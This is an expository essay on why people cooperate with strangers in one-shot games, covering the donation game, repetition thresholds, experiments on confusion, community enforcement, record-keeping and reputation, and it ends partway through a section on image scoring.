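# Why agents cooperate in one-shot encounters: reciprocity, reputation and norms, and whether they carry over to AI agents

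## The puzzle of cooperation in games played once

Cooperation, as economists and biologists use the word, means giving something up so that someone else benefits. Much of it is easy to explain. Parents feed their children, and suppliers deliver on time because they want the next order. Help between strangers who meet only once is harder to explain. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, start from everyday cases in which people give up a seat on a crowded bus, hold a door open, help a parent get a pram down the stairs, or give money to charities whose beneficiaries they will never meet. The helper loses something, if only a little, and has no obvious way of getting it back.

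Game theorists study such meetings as one-shot games, which the same players play together only once. For decades, experimenters have had paid volunteers play these games, and many cooperate where someone who cared only about money would not. Economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists disagree about why. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about AI agents, programs that act for a person or a firm (their principal) and may deal with thousands of counterparts. They already test language models in the same games.

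### The donation game

The simplest model of the problem is the donation game. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to help. Helping, or cooperating, costs the helper c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. Refusing, or defecting, costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these (the row player's comes first in each cell):

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
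|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Facing a defector, she earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting therefore always leaves her better off by exactly 1, the amount she would have given up by helping. Game theorists say that defection dominates, meaning that it is the best reply whatever the other player does, so guessing that choice correctly doesn't help. Two players who both reason this way earn 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

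Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers label its four payoffs T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone), and require T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest total. Here T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, so both conditions hold.

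### What repetition changes

Now suppose the two players may meet again. After each round, another follows with probability δ (the continuation probability), so the expected number of rounds is n = 1/(1 − δ). A player can then decide whether to help based on what the other player did earlier, which is called direct reciprocity. The harshest such rule is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

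Would it pay to defect against someone who follows that rule? A player who cooperates throughout earns b − c in every round, so she can expect

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round takes b at once and gets nothing afterwards, because from then on both players defect. Cooperating is at least as good if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which rearranges to

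δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold continuation probability is 1/3, at which cooperating throughout and defecting at once are both worth exactly 3. Defecting later does no better, since the players face the same prospects at the start of every round. The threat is also credible, because defecting is the best reply to a player who will always defect. At this threshold, the game lasts only one and a half rounds on average.

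That calculation assumes the player knows she is facing grim trigger. If she thinks it equally likely that the other player always defects, then following grim trigger herself brings 2/(1 − δ) half the time and −1 the other half, while defecting from the start brings 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The two strategies break even at δ = 1/2, which is noticeably higher than the threshold when she is certain she faces grim trigger.

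Uncertainty of this sort is hard to avoid, because cooperation is only one of many patterns that repetition can make stable. According to the folk theorem of game theory, if the future matters enough, almost any pattern of play can be stable, provided that it gives each player more than she could secure for herself against the worst the other can do. In the donation game that guaranteed minimum is 0. Mutual help can therefore last, but so can a lopsided arrangement in which one player helps every round and averages 0.5, while the other helps every second round and averages 2.5. Permanent mutual defection is also stable, whatever δ is. Anyone who explains cooperation by repetition alone still has to explain why people arrive at it rather than at one of the alternatives.

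Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that difficulty by having people play a computer program after telling them it would follow grim trigger. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points a round, mutual defection 30, and defecting against a cooperating program 120, which puts the threshold for cooperation at a continuation probability of δ = 0.5. Each person played 24 repeated games, four at each of six values of δ. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. People therefore respond strongly to the prospect of another round, but they also make mistakes. In this experiment, 52% of them cooperated at least once after having already defected in the same game, when the program would defect in every remaining round and cooperating could only lose them points.

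None of this applies to the one-shot game, because δ is 0 there, so the condition δ ≥ c/b fails for every positive cost, however large the benefit.

### How often people cooperate anyway

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and concluded that the results were usually inconsistent with pure self-interest. Across 37 studies, people cooperated 47.4% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 5% to 96.9%. That average is a poor estimate of cooperation in a single anonymous encounter. Much of the early literature used repeated games, where cooperating can benefit a player in later rounds, and Sally found the gap between theory and behaviour widest when language was involved.

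A newer survey concentrates on the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated two reasons to defect. Her risk index, (P − S)/P, is the share of the safe payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Her temptation index, (T − R)/T, measures what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and temptation the differences between games with a known number of rounds. (Neither index suits every game. In the donation game above P is 0, so the risk index would divide by zero.)

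The risk result has not held up well. In some of the 73 games behind it, participants played many games in a row against changing partners, so these were one-shot only in a loose sense. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) re-ran Mengel's analysis on the 36 games that met both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The effect of risk shrank to a fifth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. Because low statistical power could explain this with so few games left, they also ran their own experiments, with 1,993 participants in total.

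The main design held R at 500 points and combined high and low values of risk, temptation and efficiency to make eight games. Efficiency is (R − P)/R, which measures how much mutual cooperation improves on mutual defection. In the first study, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 online workers played all eight games without learning any results until the end. In the second, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The two options had the neutral labels A and B, and everyone had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing.

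| T | P | S | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

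Roughly three to six people in ten cooperated, depending on who they were and the payoffs. The stakes were small (participants in the second study earned $3.13 on average). Temptation clearly lowered cooperation when people played all eight games and could compare them, but not when they saw only one, which is closer to a real encounter with a stranger. Risk made no significant difference in either design. Only efficiency mattered in both, and its effect was modest. Moving from the low to the high value raised cooperation by about seven percentage points in the second study. This effect may not extend to larger groups. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) reports no significant increase in cooperation from raising the return on contributions to a shared project.

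A player who cared only about her own points would ignore all three indices, since defection dominates in every row. A player who responds to them either cares about something besides her own points or has misunderstood the game.

### Are the cooperators confused?

The strongest evidence for the second possibility comes from public goods games, which are prisoner's dilemmas for more than two players. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenter increases the total contributed and divides it equally among all members, so each unit contributed earns the group more than one unit but returns less than one to the contributor. In a single round, a player who wants to maximise her own income should give nothing. Many players instead match what they expect others to give. Economists usually call them conditional cooperators and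 attribute their behaviour to a sense of fairness.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, tested whether confusion explains contributions by having people play in groups where they knew all the other members were computers. Nobody else gains from a person's contributions in such a group, so any contributions look like mistakes. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, used computer partners to study player types. They found that people fell into the same types when they played with computers, including apparent conditional cooperators. People who gave more to computers also gave more to humans, those who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and passing the usual control questions did not guarantee understanding. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation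 in Public Good Games*, about half of players count as conditional cooperators even when no human would benefit.

Researchers also dispute why contributions decline when groups play many rounds. The usual explanation is that conditional cooperators become disappointed with free-riders. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, pointed out that players normally see their own earnings as well as other people's choices, so they might instead be learning how to make money. They showed people the two kinds of information separately, and the results favoured learning as the explanation.

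In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) responded with two experiments in which participants got more training and had to pass a quiz before continuing. This time, the mix of player types differed depending on whether participants were playing with humans or computers, and people gave significantly more to humans. At most 4% still misunderstood the game, as measured by Wang and colleagues' own test question.

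But how many participants seem confused depends a good deal on the question they are asked. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her own benefit in a one-shot game, given that the others had put in 30 (the answer is nothing). Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the income-maximising contribution depends on what the others do (it doesn't). Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the participants in Wang's second experiment got the older question wrong, even after the training. Some of them may have believed that their choice could influence the others within the same round. This seems to me a serious objection to dismissing confusion too quickly, because a player can work out one case correctly and still not see that defection dominates, and dominance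 is what makes the game a dilemma.

The objection is serious. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues ran no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell what the extra training achieved. They also point to the substantial sums that participants still gave to computers. Wang and colleagues interpret those sums differently, suggesting that people may have been following a social norm, a shared rule of conduct, even where it had no point. If so, giving to a computer is not a reliable measure of confusion, because a habit of contributing would produce the same behaviour as a mistake about the payoffs.

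Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested more directly whether people give because they are confused. They told some participants which strategies maximise individual income and which maximise group income, and told others nothing. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is evidence against the view that most giving comes from not knowing the selfish strategy.

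The two-player prisoner's dilemma is simpler than a public goods game, but players still show signs of confusion. In the second study by Gächter and colleagues, most participants expected the other player to choose whichever option was labelled A, regardless of the payoffs. The robot experiment gives a rough idea of how much cooperation error could produce. Duffy and colleagues used payoffs for T, R and P (120, 75 and 30) in the same proportions as those in the third and fourth rows of the table above (800, 500 and 200). In those two rows, students facing another person cooperated in 36% and 38% of cases. People facing the robot at δ = 0.1, where cooperating was a mistake, did so in 9.5% of cases. The comparison is weak evidence because the volunteers were different and the robot's opponents had more practice, but it suggests that confusion accounts for a meaningful part of one-shot cooperation,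 though probably not most of it.

### Two kinds of anonymity

Experimenters usually call these games anonymous, a word that covers two separate conditions. Under partner anonymity, the players cannot recognise each other if they meet again. Under audience anonymity, no third party learns what either player did.

An encounter can have partner anonymity without audience anonymity, or the reverse. A tourist who leaves no tip in front of her colleagues effectively has partner anonymity, since the waiter will have forgotten her by next year, but she has an audience. Two firms with a confidential contract have no audience, but each knows whom to avoid next time. Partner anonymity rules out direct reciprocity even if the pair meets again, and audience anonymity rules out indirect reciprocity, in which third parties treat a person according to how she has treated others. Raihani and Bshary treat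 the two separately for this reason, and they cite evidence that people respond to both, giving more in public than in private and less when an interaction is about to end or will not recur. An experiment that removes only one of these incentives leaves the other as a possible explanation for cooperation.

### Motives and origins

Suppose a player understands the donation game perfectly, is anonymous in both senses, and helps anyway. One kind of explanation is a motive, such as caring about the other player. If she values each unit the other receives at a fraction α of a unit of her own, helping is worth αb − c to her, so with b = 3 and c = 1 she helps whenever α exceeds 1/3. The money payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, but they no longer reflect how much she values each outcome.

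Suppose instead that she feels guilty only about letting down someone who helped her, and that the guilt is as unpleasant as losing g units. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, she helps when pg exceeds c. With g = 2, she helps if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. A dislike of unequal outcomes has a similar effect, since a player who defects on a cooperator finishes four units ahead. Either motive would explain why people tend to cooperate when they expect the other player to. Gächter and colleagues found this pattern among both the students and the online workers they asked about their expectations. The pattern doesn't prove that people have these motives, though, because Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that people also matched the contributions of computers.

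If people help strangers out of guilt or generosity, we still have to explain why they have these motives, since acting on them costs money every time. Raihani and Bshary ask under what conditions natural selection could have favoured such a psychology. "She helped because she would have felt guilty" and "people feel guilt because their ancestors usually met again" can both be true, and evidence for the first is not evidence against the second.

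According to some explanations of the origins of cooperation, everyday encounters are not prisoner's dilemmas. They may be snowdrift games, in which cooperating alone still beats mutual defection (S is larger than P), so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Or two strangers may split one exchange into small steps, each stopping if the other stops, which turns a single meeting into a repeated game. Both possibilities may matter a good deal outside the laboratory, but neither applies to an experiment in which each player makes one choice and the experimenter has fixed the payoffs.

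The remaining explanations fall into two groups, depending on whether the player can recover the cost of helping. In the first group, the two players meet only once, but what a player does now changes how she fares with other people. A market trader may never see a particular customer again, but she does better by being honest if cheating him would lose her more than c in later business. Reputation, enforcement by a whole community and competition to be chosen as a partner belong to this group. In the second group, the player gets nothing back from helping, and she follows a decision rule that was formed elsewhere. The rule may be left over from a world of repeated meetings (the mismatch hypothesis), a habit from daily life, or a product of competition between groups.

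Anonymous one-shot experiments remove the links to other encounters as far as an experimenter can. Any cooperation that remains, after allowing for participants who misunderstood the game, is therefore evidence that people follow a rule they formed elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about why people cooperate on a bus, in a market or at a restaurant, where encounters are usually still linked to others.

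## Community enforcement among people who do not know each other

A player may treat a stranger well because cheating him would eventually make others in the group stop cooperating with her. Economists call this community enforcement. It could work in a village where everyone hears who did what. More surprisingly, Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that it can work even when each player knows only what has happened to her and cannot tell one partner from another.

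### How one defection spreads

Kandori's strategy is a version of grim trigger aimed at the whole group. A player cooperates until someone defects on her, and from then on she defects on everyone, because she can't identify the culprit. Her new partners react the same way, so defection spreads through the group and eventually reaches the person who started it.

Four players, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, split into two pairs at random each round and play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Any two of them meet with probability 1/3 in a given round. If everyone always cooperates, each player's expected total payoff is (b − c)/(1 − δ).

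Now suppose Ann defects on Ben in the first round. She gains b, and Ben becomes a defector too. Two things can happen in the next round:

- With probability 1/3, Ann meets Ben again and earns nothing. Cara and Dev meet each other and notice nothing, so Ann faces the same prospects a round later.
- With probability 2/3, Ann meets Cara or Dev and gains b again, while Ben defects on the other one. All four players are now defectors, and Ann earns nothing from then on.

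Call the value of Ann's prospects at the start of that second round W. Then W = (1/3)δW + (2/3)b, which gives W = 2b/(3 − δ). Her total from defecting is

b + δW = b(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

Cooperation holds if its payoff, (b − c)/(1 − δ), is at least as large as the payoff from defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition becomes 3δ² + 4δ − 3 ≥ 0, so δ must be at least about 0.54, compared with 0.33 for a fixed pair. At δ = 0.5, Ann would earn 4 by cooperating and 4.2 by defecting. At δ = 0.6, she would earn 5 by cooperating and 4.5 by defecting. The group needs a higher δ than the pair because the punishment arrives later, and Ann may exploit someone else in the meantime.

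The threat also has to be credible, which means that Ben, who did nothing wrong, must prefer to defect even though this helps destroy cooperation that he benefits from. Suppose he cooperates for one more round before giving up. This lowers his payoff in that round by 1. With probability 2/3 his partner has not yet seen a defection, and if he cooperates, she still won't have seen one. He then has a 1/3 chance of meeting her in the following round, when he could gain 3 by defecting against her. The delay is therefore worth at most 2/3 × 1/3 × 3 = 2/3, which is less than the 1 he loses, so Ben does better by defecting at once.

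### Patience, group size and mistakes

That last step fails when the benefit is larger. If b = 10 and c = 1, Ben's delay is worth up to 20/9, and he would rather hold back the infection whenever δ exceeds 0.45. Patient players care too much about future cooperation to carry out the punishment, so the threat of it does not deter defection.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and certain numbers signal all players to forget the past and start cooperating again. What a player does today then matters only until the next restart. If δ = 0.9 and restarts come with probability 2/3, players weigh the consequences of a defection as if δ were 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. In the game with b = 10, 0.3 is high enough to deter Ann (she needs about 0.23) and low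 enough that Ben is willing to punish. Ellison also showed that players can do without the shared signal if they react to a given defection only in certain rounds.

The restarts also help with mistakes. Under Kandori's original strategy, a single accidental defection eventually ends cooperation for good. In Ellison's version, cooperation resumes after a limited number of rounds, so the players still cooperate nearly all the time if mistakes are rare enough.

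To see how much group size matters, we can repeat the calculation for six players. The right-hand column of this table shows, for comparison, the case where players recognise each other and each pair responds only to its own past encounters.

| Players in the group | δ needed with contagion | δ needed if each pair keeps its own score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

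Contagion requires less patience than private grudges do, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection spreads through a thousand people in little more than a dozen rounds, whereas any two of those people would meet about once in a thousand rounds. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this literature, Wolitzky (2022) notes that the required patience depends only on the logarithm of the group's size.

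Mistakes are a worse problem in large groups. If each player makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds, a group of four has one about every 25 rounds, while a group of a thousand averages ten per round. Ellison's result applies when mistakes become very rare in a group of fixed size, and it doesn't extend to groups that grow while each member's error rate stays the same.

People who always defect do even more damage. Wolitzky describes a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya, in which each member of an anonymous group has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. As the group grows, average earnings fall towards those of universal defection, however patient everyone else is. Suppose a group has a thousand members, each with a 1% chance of being such a defector. Ten defectors and eleven defectors are almost equally likely (12.6% and 11.4%). An ordinary member who decides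 to defect forever makes a group with ten look like a group with eleven. If the others reacted strongly to that difference, they would constantly punish each other because of chance variation in the number of defectors. So they can't react strongly, and the ordinary member can defect without consequences.

This seems to me the most damaging result for contagion as an explanation of cooperation in real societies, since any large population contains some people who defect whatever others do. Letting players identify their partners is not enough to solve the problem either. In each round, a player learns only what her current partner did, so she would need about as many rounds as there are people to keep track of everybody. Punishment would then come too late to deter anyone, unless pairs meet often enough to discipline each other without help. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, gossip does solve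 the problem, because a partner who shares her opinion of everyone else provides far more information in one meeting than a single action could.

### What a record has to contain

Another remedy is to give each person a record that new partners can read. In principle, a very simple record is enough. A player's record could count as good if each of her past encounters ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and bad otherwise. Two players with good records then cooperate, and both players defect if at least one record is bad.

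Two players with good records face the same choice as a fixed pair, so cooperation again requires only δ ≥ c/b. The size of the population does not matter, because punishment does not depend on defection spreading from player to player.

In this bare version, a cooperator who meets a cheat also gets a bad record and keeps it forever. This does no harm if nobody ever errs, but real records contain errors. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, therefore let players regain good standing, and proved that such records can support cooperation when errors are rare and people stay in the population for a long time.

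Clark and colleagues call this record second-order because it covers the partner's actions as well as the player's. A first-order record lists only the player's own actions, so it does not show whether a player defected on a cheat or on an honest partner.

In the donation game, defecting saves c whoever the partner is, and with a first-order record the future loss from defecting is also the same for every partner. If that loss is more than c, players cooperate with everyone, including known cheats, so cheating goes unpunished. If it is less than c, they cooperate with no one. They are willing to treat honest partners and cheats differently only if the loss is exactly c, which leaves them indifferent between cooperating and defecting every time they choose.

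Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, built an equilibrium on this indifference. In a simple example of such an equilibrium, everyone always helps a partner who helped in the previous round, and helps a partner who defected with probability 1 − c/(δb). With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, that probability is about 0.63. Helping today costs 1 and raises the chance of receiving help tomorrow by 0.37, which is worth 0.9 × 0.37 × 3, or about 1. Nobody gains by deviating from the rule, and if everyone follows it, everyone helps.

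Cooperation is fragile when players are indifferent between following the rule and ignoring it, because anyone who finds it slightly tiresome to look up records has no reason to bother. Clark and colleagues accept only equilibria in which players strictly prefer to do what they are supposed to do, and no pair settles on an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have sustained. Under that standard, first-order records cannot support cooperation in the donation game. They can support it in some other prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting gains a player less against a cooperator than against a defector, if further conditions hold. First-order records also work better if players can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with them, because nobody profits from refusing an honest partner and so such refusals don't need to be deterred.

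Real platforms differ in this respect. On eBay, as Clark and colleagues describe it, a buyer can see how a seller has behaved but not how the seller's earlier partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback a person's past partners received. Any such system depends on people keeping their records. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found that if players can erase their first-order records, those records support no cooperation by the same strict standard.

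### What people do when partners change

All these results concern whether a group could sustain cooperation. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so experiments are needed to find out whether real groups cooperate.

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested this with 344 students in groups of 14 or 6, with δ = 0.9. The payoffs were equivalent to a donation game with b = 2c. Contagion could have sustained full cooperation in every group (the method above gives a minimum δ of about 0.74 for groups of six). Some students kept the same partner throughout a game, while others changed partners at random every round.

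Cooperation started at similar levels in groups with fixed partners and groups with changing partners. It rose with experience when partners were fixed but fell towards zero when they changed. Smaller groups and information about a partner's last action did little to help. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed to changing partners partway through a session, cooperation collapsed immediately.

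In some sessions the experimenters also asked each person how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before she would cooperate in a single game. Depending on the session, between 21% and 50% answered that they would never cooperate. The rest required eight cooperators on average. Many people in these groups were therefore willing to cooperate if enough others did, but a minority of defectors could put them off.

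Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, got much more cooperation. They divided 160 students into groups of four, with b worth four times c and δ = 0.95. The formula for Ann's group gives a threshold of 0.44 for these payoffs, so contagion had a great deal of slack. Four versions of the experiment differed in what the students could see or do:

| What players could see or do | Cooperation |
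|---|---|
| See only the current partner's action | 59.5% |
| See all actions in the group, without names | 58.6% |
| See only the current partner's action, but pay 5 points to take 10 from that partner | 74.2% |
| See all actions in the group, with names | 81.5% |

Even in the version with the least information, cooperation rose with experience, from 55.2% in the first two games to 66.5% in the last two. Camera and Casari attribute the contrast with Duffy and Ochs to their smaller groups, more generous payoffs and longer games. Because all three differed, the comparison does not show which mattered most.

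The 59.5% cooperation rate probably does not show that people use contagion strategies in Kandori's form. If players punished the whole group whenever they saw a defection, showing them every action should have made the threat much stronger, because it lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.25. Yet cooperation did not rise. It rose when names were added, which allowed players to single out the person responsible. The average participant tended to defect on people who had cheated her and took little notice of how they had treated others. In a later experiment, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012, *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*) found that grim trigger described individual play poorly and that people followed a wide variety of strategies.

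The record-keeping theorems need a similar caution, because a record can make cooperation possible only if people read it and act on it. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, report that letting people see their partners' past play may not increase cooperation by itself, and they estimate that some participants always defected.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that people behave differently when they might meet the same partner again. Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens (2018), in *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas*, had 218 people at Tilburg University play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with partners redrawn each round. Some drew partners from a group of four, so they had a one in three chance of meeting the same person again in the next round. Others drew from a group of six and had a one in five chance.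 A third set never met the same partner twice, and their past partners never met each other, which ruled out contagion.

Cooperation averaged 30% in the groups of four, 16% in the groups of six and 18% among people who never met again. (Ghidoni and colleagues round the difference to about 15 percentage points.) The groups of four cooperated more from the first round, before anyone had seen how others played, but the difference had disappeared by the last round. People in these groups were also more influenced by what their previous partner had done. This fits the idea that they expected their own choices to affect how others later treated them. However, this could also happen in the groups of six, which cooperated no more than people who never met again.

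Ghidoni and colleagues pooled 23 versions of public goods games from 14 earlier studies, all with changing partners. People contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money when the chance of meeting a group member again in the next round was above 0.2. Experimenters often use these designs to study one-shot behaviour while giving people some practice. If they draw partners from a small pool, part of the cooperation they record may come from the prospect of meeting again.

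### Linking several games

In a community, how a player treats one person affects her dealings with others. Similarly, when two parties deal with each other in several matters at once, such as two firms that compete in many cities, how one treats the other in one matter can affect their dealings in the rest. They might cooperate more easily because each has more to lose.

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that dealing with each other on several identical matters doesn't make cooperation easier for two players to sustain. Wolitzky explains why using prisoner's dilemmas. Two players with ten identical games lose ten times as much when cooperation breaks down, but a player can also gain ten times as much by defecting in all ten at once, so the threshold for δ stays the same.

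Linking two games changes the minimum δ needed for cooperation when the games differ. Suppose one donation game has b = 3 and c = 1, and another has b = 3 and c = 2. Played separately, they need a δ of at least 1/3 and 2/3. If the players treat a defection in either game as the end of cooperation in both, the combined game has a total benefit of 6 and a total cost of 3, so it needs a δ of only 1/2. At δ = 0.55, the players could not sustain cooperation in the second game alone, but they can sustain it in both linked games because defecting in the second would also end cooperation in the first.

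Linking games can also make cooperation easier when a player can defect in only one at a time. Say the players have two identical games with b = 3 and c = 1, and a coin flip decides which one they play each round. If the games are separate, a player who defects risks future cooperation only in that game, and cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2. If they are linked, she risks future cooperation in both, and a δ of 1/3 is enough. Community enforcement works for the same reason, since Ann can cheat only one person per round but risks losing everyone's cooperation.

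*Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser, Nowak and Hilbe, 2020) examines whether players would learn to link their games. It models pairs who play several repeated games in parallel and can respond in one game to what happened in another. In the simulations, where successful strategies spread at the expense of others, players came to use these links as leverage and cooperated more than players who kept the games separate.

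### Embeddedness and the Maghribi traders

An embedded game is a single encounter whose outcome affects what a player gains or loses in other encounters. The term "embedded" comes from sociology. In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), Mark Granovetter criticised economists for treating people as isolated decision-makers, and other sociologists for treating them as obediently following norms they had absorbed. He argued that both ignored people's actual relationships. A buyer trusts a supplier because she, or someone she knows, has dealt with him before, which is better evidence than any general belief about human honesty. Granovetter did not think such ties guaranteed good behaviour, because the trust they create also gives people greater opportunities for fraud.

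Wolitzky reports a study by Dean Karlan and colleagues that tests a version of this idea in two shantytown communities in Lima. In their model, friends vouch for a borrower, who loses those friendships if she doesn't repay. The weakest relationship in the chain connecting her to a lender therefore limits how much she can borrow. The researchers asked residents whom they spent time with and from whom they had borrowed. The answers supported the prediction about weak relationships, and direct and indirect ties mattered about equally for borrowing.

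The best-known historical case, the Maghribi traders, is more contested. They were Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily have stolen from them. Avner Greif argued that the merchants kept agents honest by acting as a coalition. In his account, members hired agents from within the group, shared news about them by letter, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member. An agent who dealt with a merchant only once could therefore still lose his whole livelihood by cheating him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* lists the traders among the prominent examples of community enforcement.

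Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the evidence in 2012 and argued that the letters do not show a coalition that collectively shut out cheats. They pointed to merchants who took disputes to court and did business with people outside the group, and concluded that the traders combined ordinary legal enforcement and personal reputation. Greif replied that they had misread the documents and that courts played only a small part in relations between merchants and their agents.

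The dispute is hard to settle partly because a successful threat leaves few traces. If agents believed that the whole group would refuse to employ a cheat, few would have cheated, and the letters would mention few boycotts, just as they would if there had been no coalition. Better evidence would be a case in which an agent gave up a dishonest profit because he feared how merchants he had never worked for would respond, or a merchant turned down a good agent because of what the agent had done to someone else.

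## Reputation: how strangers' past conduct guides help

A merchant who turns away an agent for cheating somebody else is acting on the agent's reputation. Cooperation that rests on such behaviour is called indirect reciprocity. Under contagion, described in the previous section, people punish a whole group because nobody can identify the culprit. Reputation lets them punish the person responsible, but only if news about her reaches people she has not met yet.

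In the models, one person, the donor, decides whether to give up c so that another, the recipient, gains b. An observer uses an assessment rule to assign the donor a good or bad standing based on what she does, and the news spreads. When she later needs help, a new donor looks at her standing and follows an action rule, which is usually to help people in good standing and refuse those in bad standing.

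### How much people need to know

Nowak and Sigmund showed in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (both 1998) that reputation can sustain cooperation only if the chance q of knowing a recipient's standing exceeds c/b, where c is what a donor gives up by helping and b is what the recipient gains. To see why, suppose that donors help everyone except people they know to be bad, including strangers whose record they don't know, and that each person has one chance to give and one to receive per round. Someone who helps gains b − c per round. Someone who never helps receives b only when the donor doesn't know their record, which averages (1 − q)b. Helping therefore yields more only when q > c/b.

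Someone who always helps pays c and always receives help, so she earns b − c. Someone who never helps pays nothing. Donors who know her standing refuse her, but a share 1 − q of them don't know it and help her anyway, so she earns (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the probability q that donors know the recipient's standing must exceed one third. At q = 0.5, a helper earns 2 per round and a defector 1.5. At q = 0.2, the helper still earns 2, but the defector earns 2.4. The threshold c/b is the same as for δ in a repeated game, because q and δ both measure how likely a refusal is to have consequences. If people also value the next round at only a fraction γ of the present one, the condition becomes γq > c/b, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports for image scoring, a simple assessment rule described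 below. At γ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.37.

The effect of incomplete information depends on what people don't know. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, distinguish standings that a donor hasn't heard about from acts that nobody observed. The calculation above covers the first case. In the second, suppose everyone knows everyone's current standing, but observers see only a fraction q of acts. If they see someone refuse to help, her standing stays bad until they see her help, which takes 1/q rounds on average. At q = 0.2, refusing saves her 1 but carries a one in five chance of losing five rounds of help worth 3 each, an expected loss of 3. (With γ = 0.9 the loss falls to about 1.9, which still deters her.) Here rare observation mostly delays the consequences. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*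 similarly finds that incomplete observation mainly affects how the population approaches its long-run state, in a model where standing and help are matters of degree.

### Image scoring and its flaw

Nowak and Sigmund's assessment rule, image scoring, starts everyone at a score of 0, adds a point for each act of help and subtracts one for each refusal. A player's strategy is a number k, and she helps anyone whose score is at least k.

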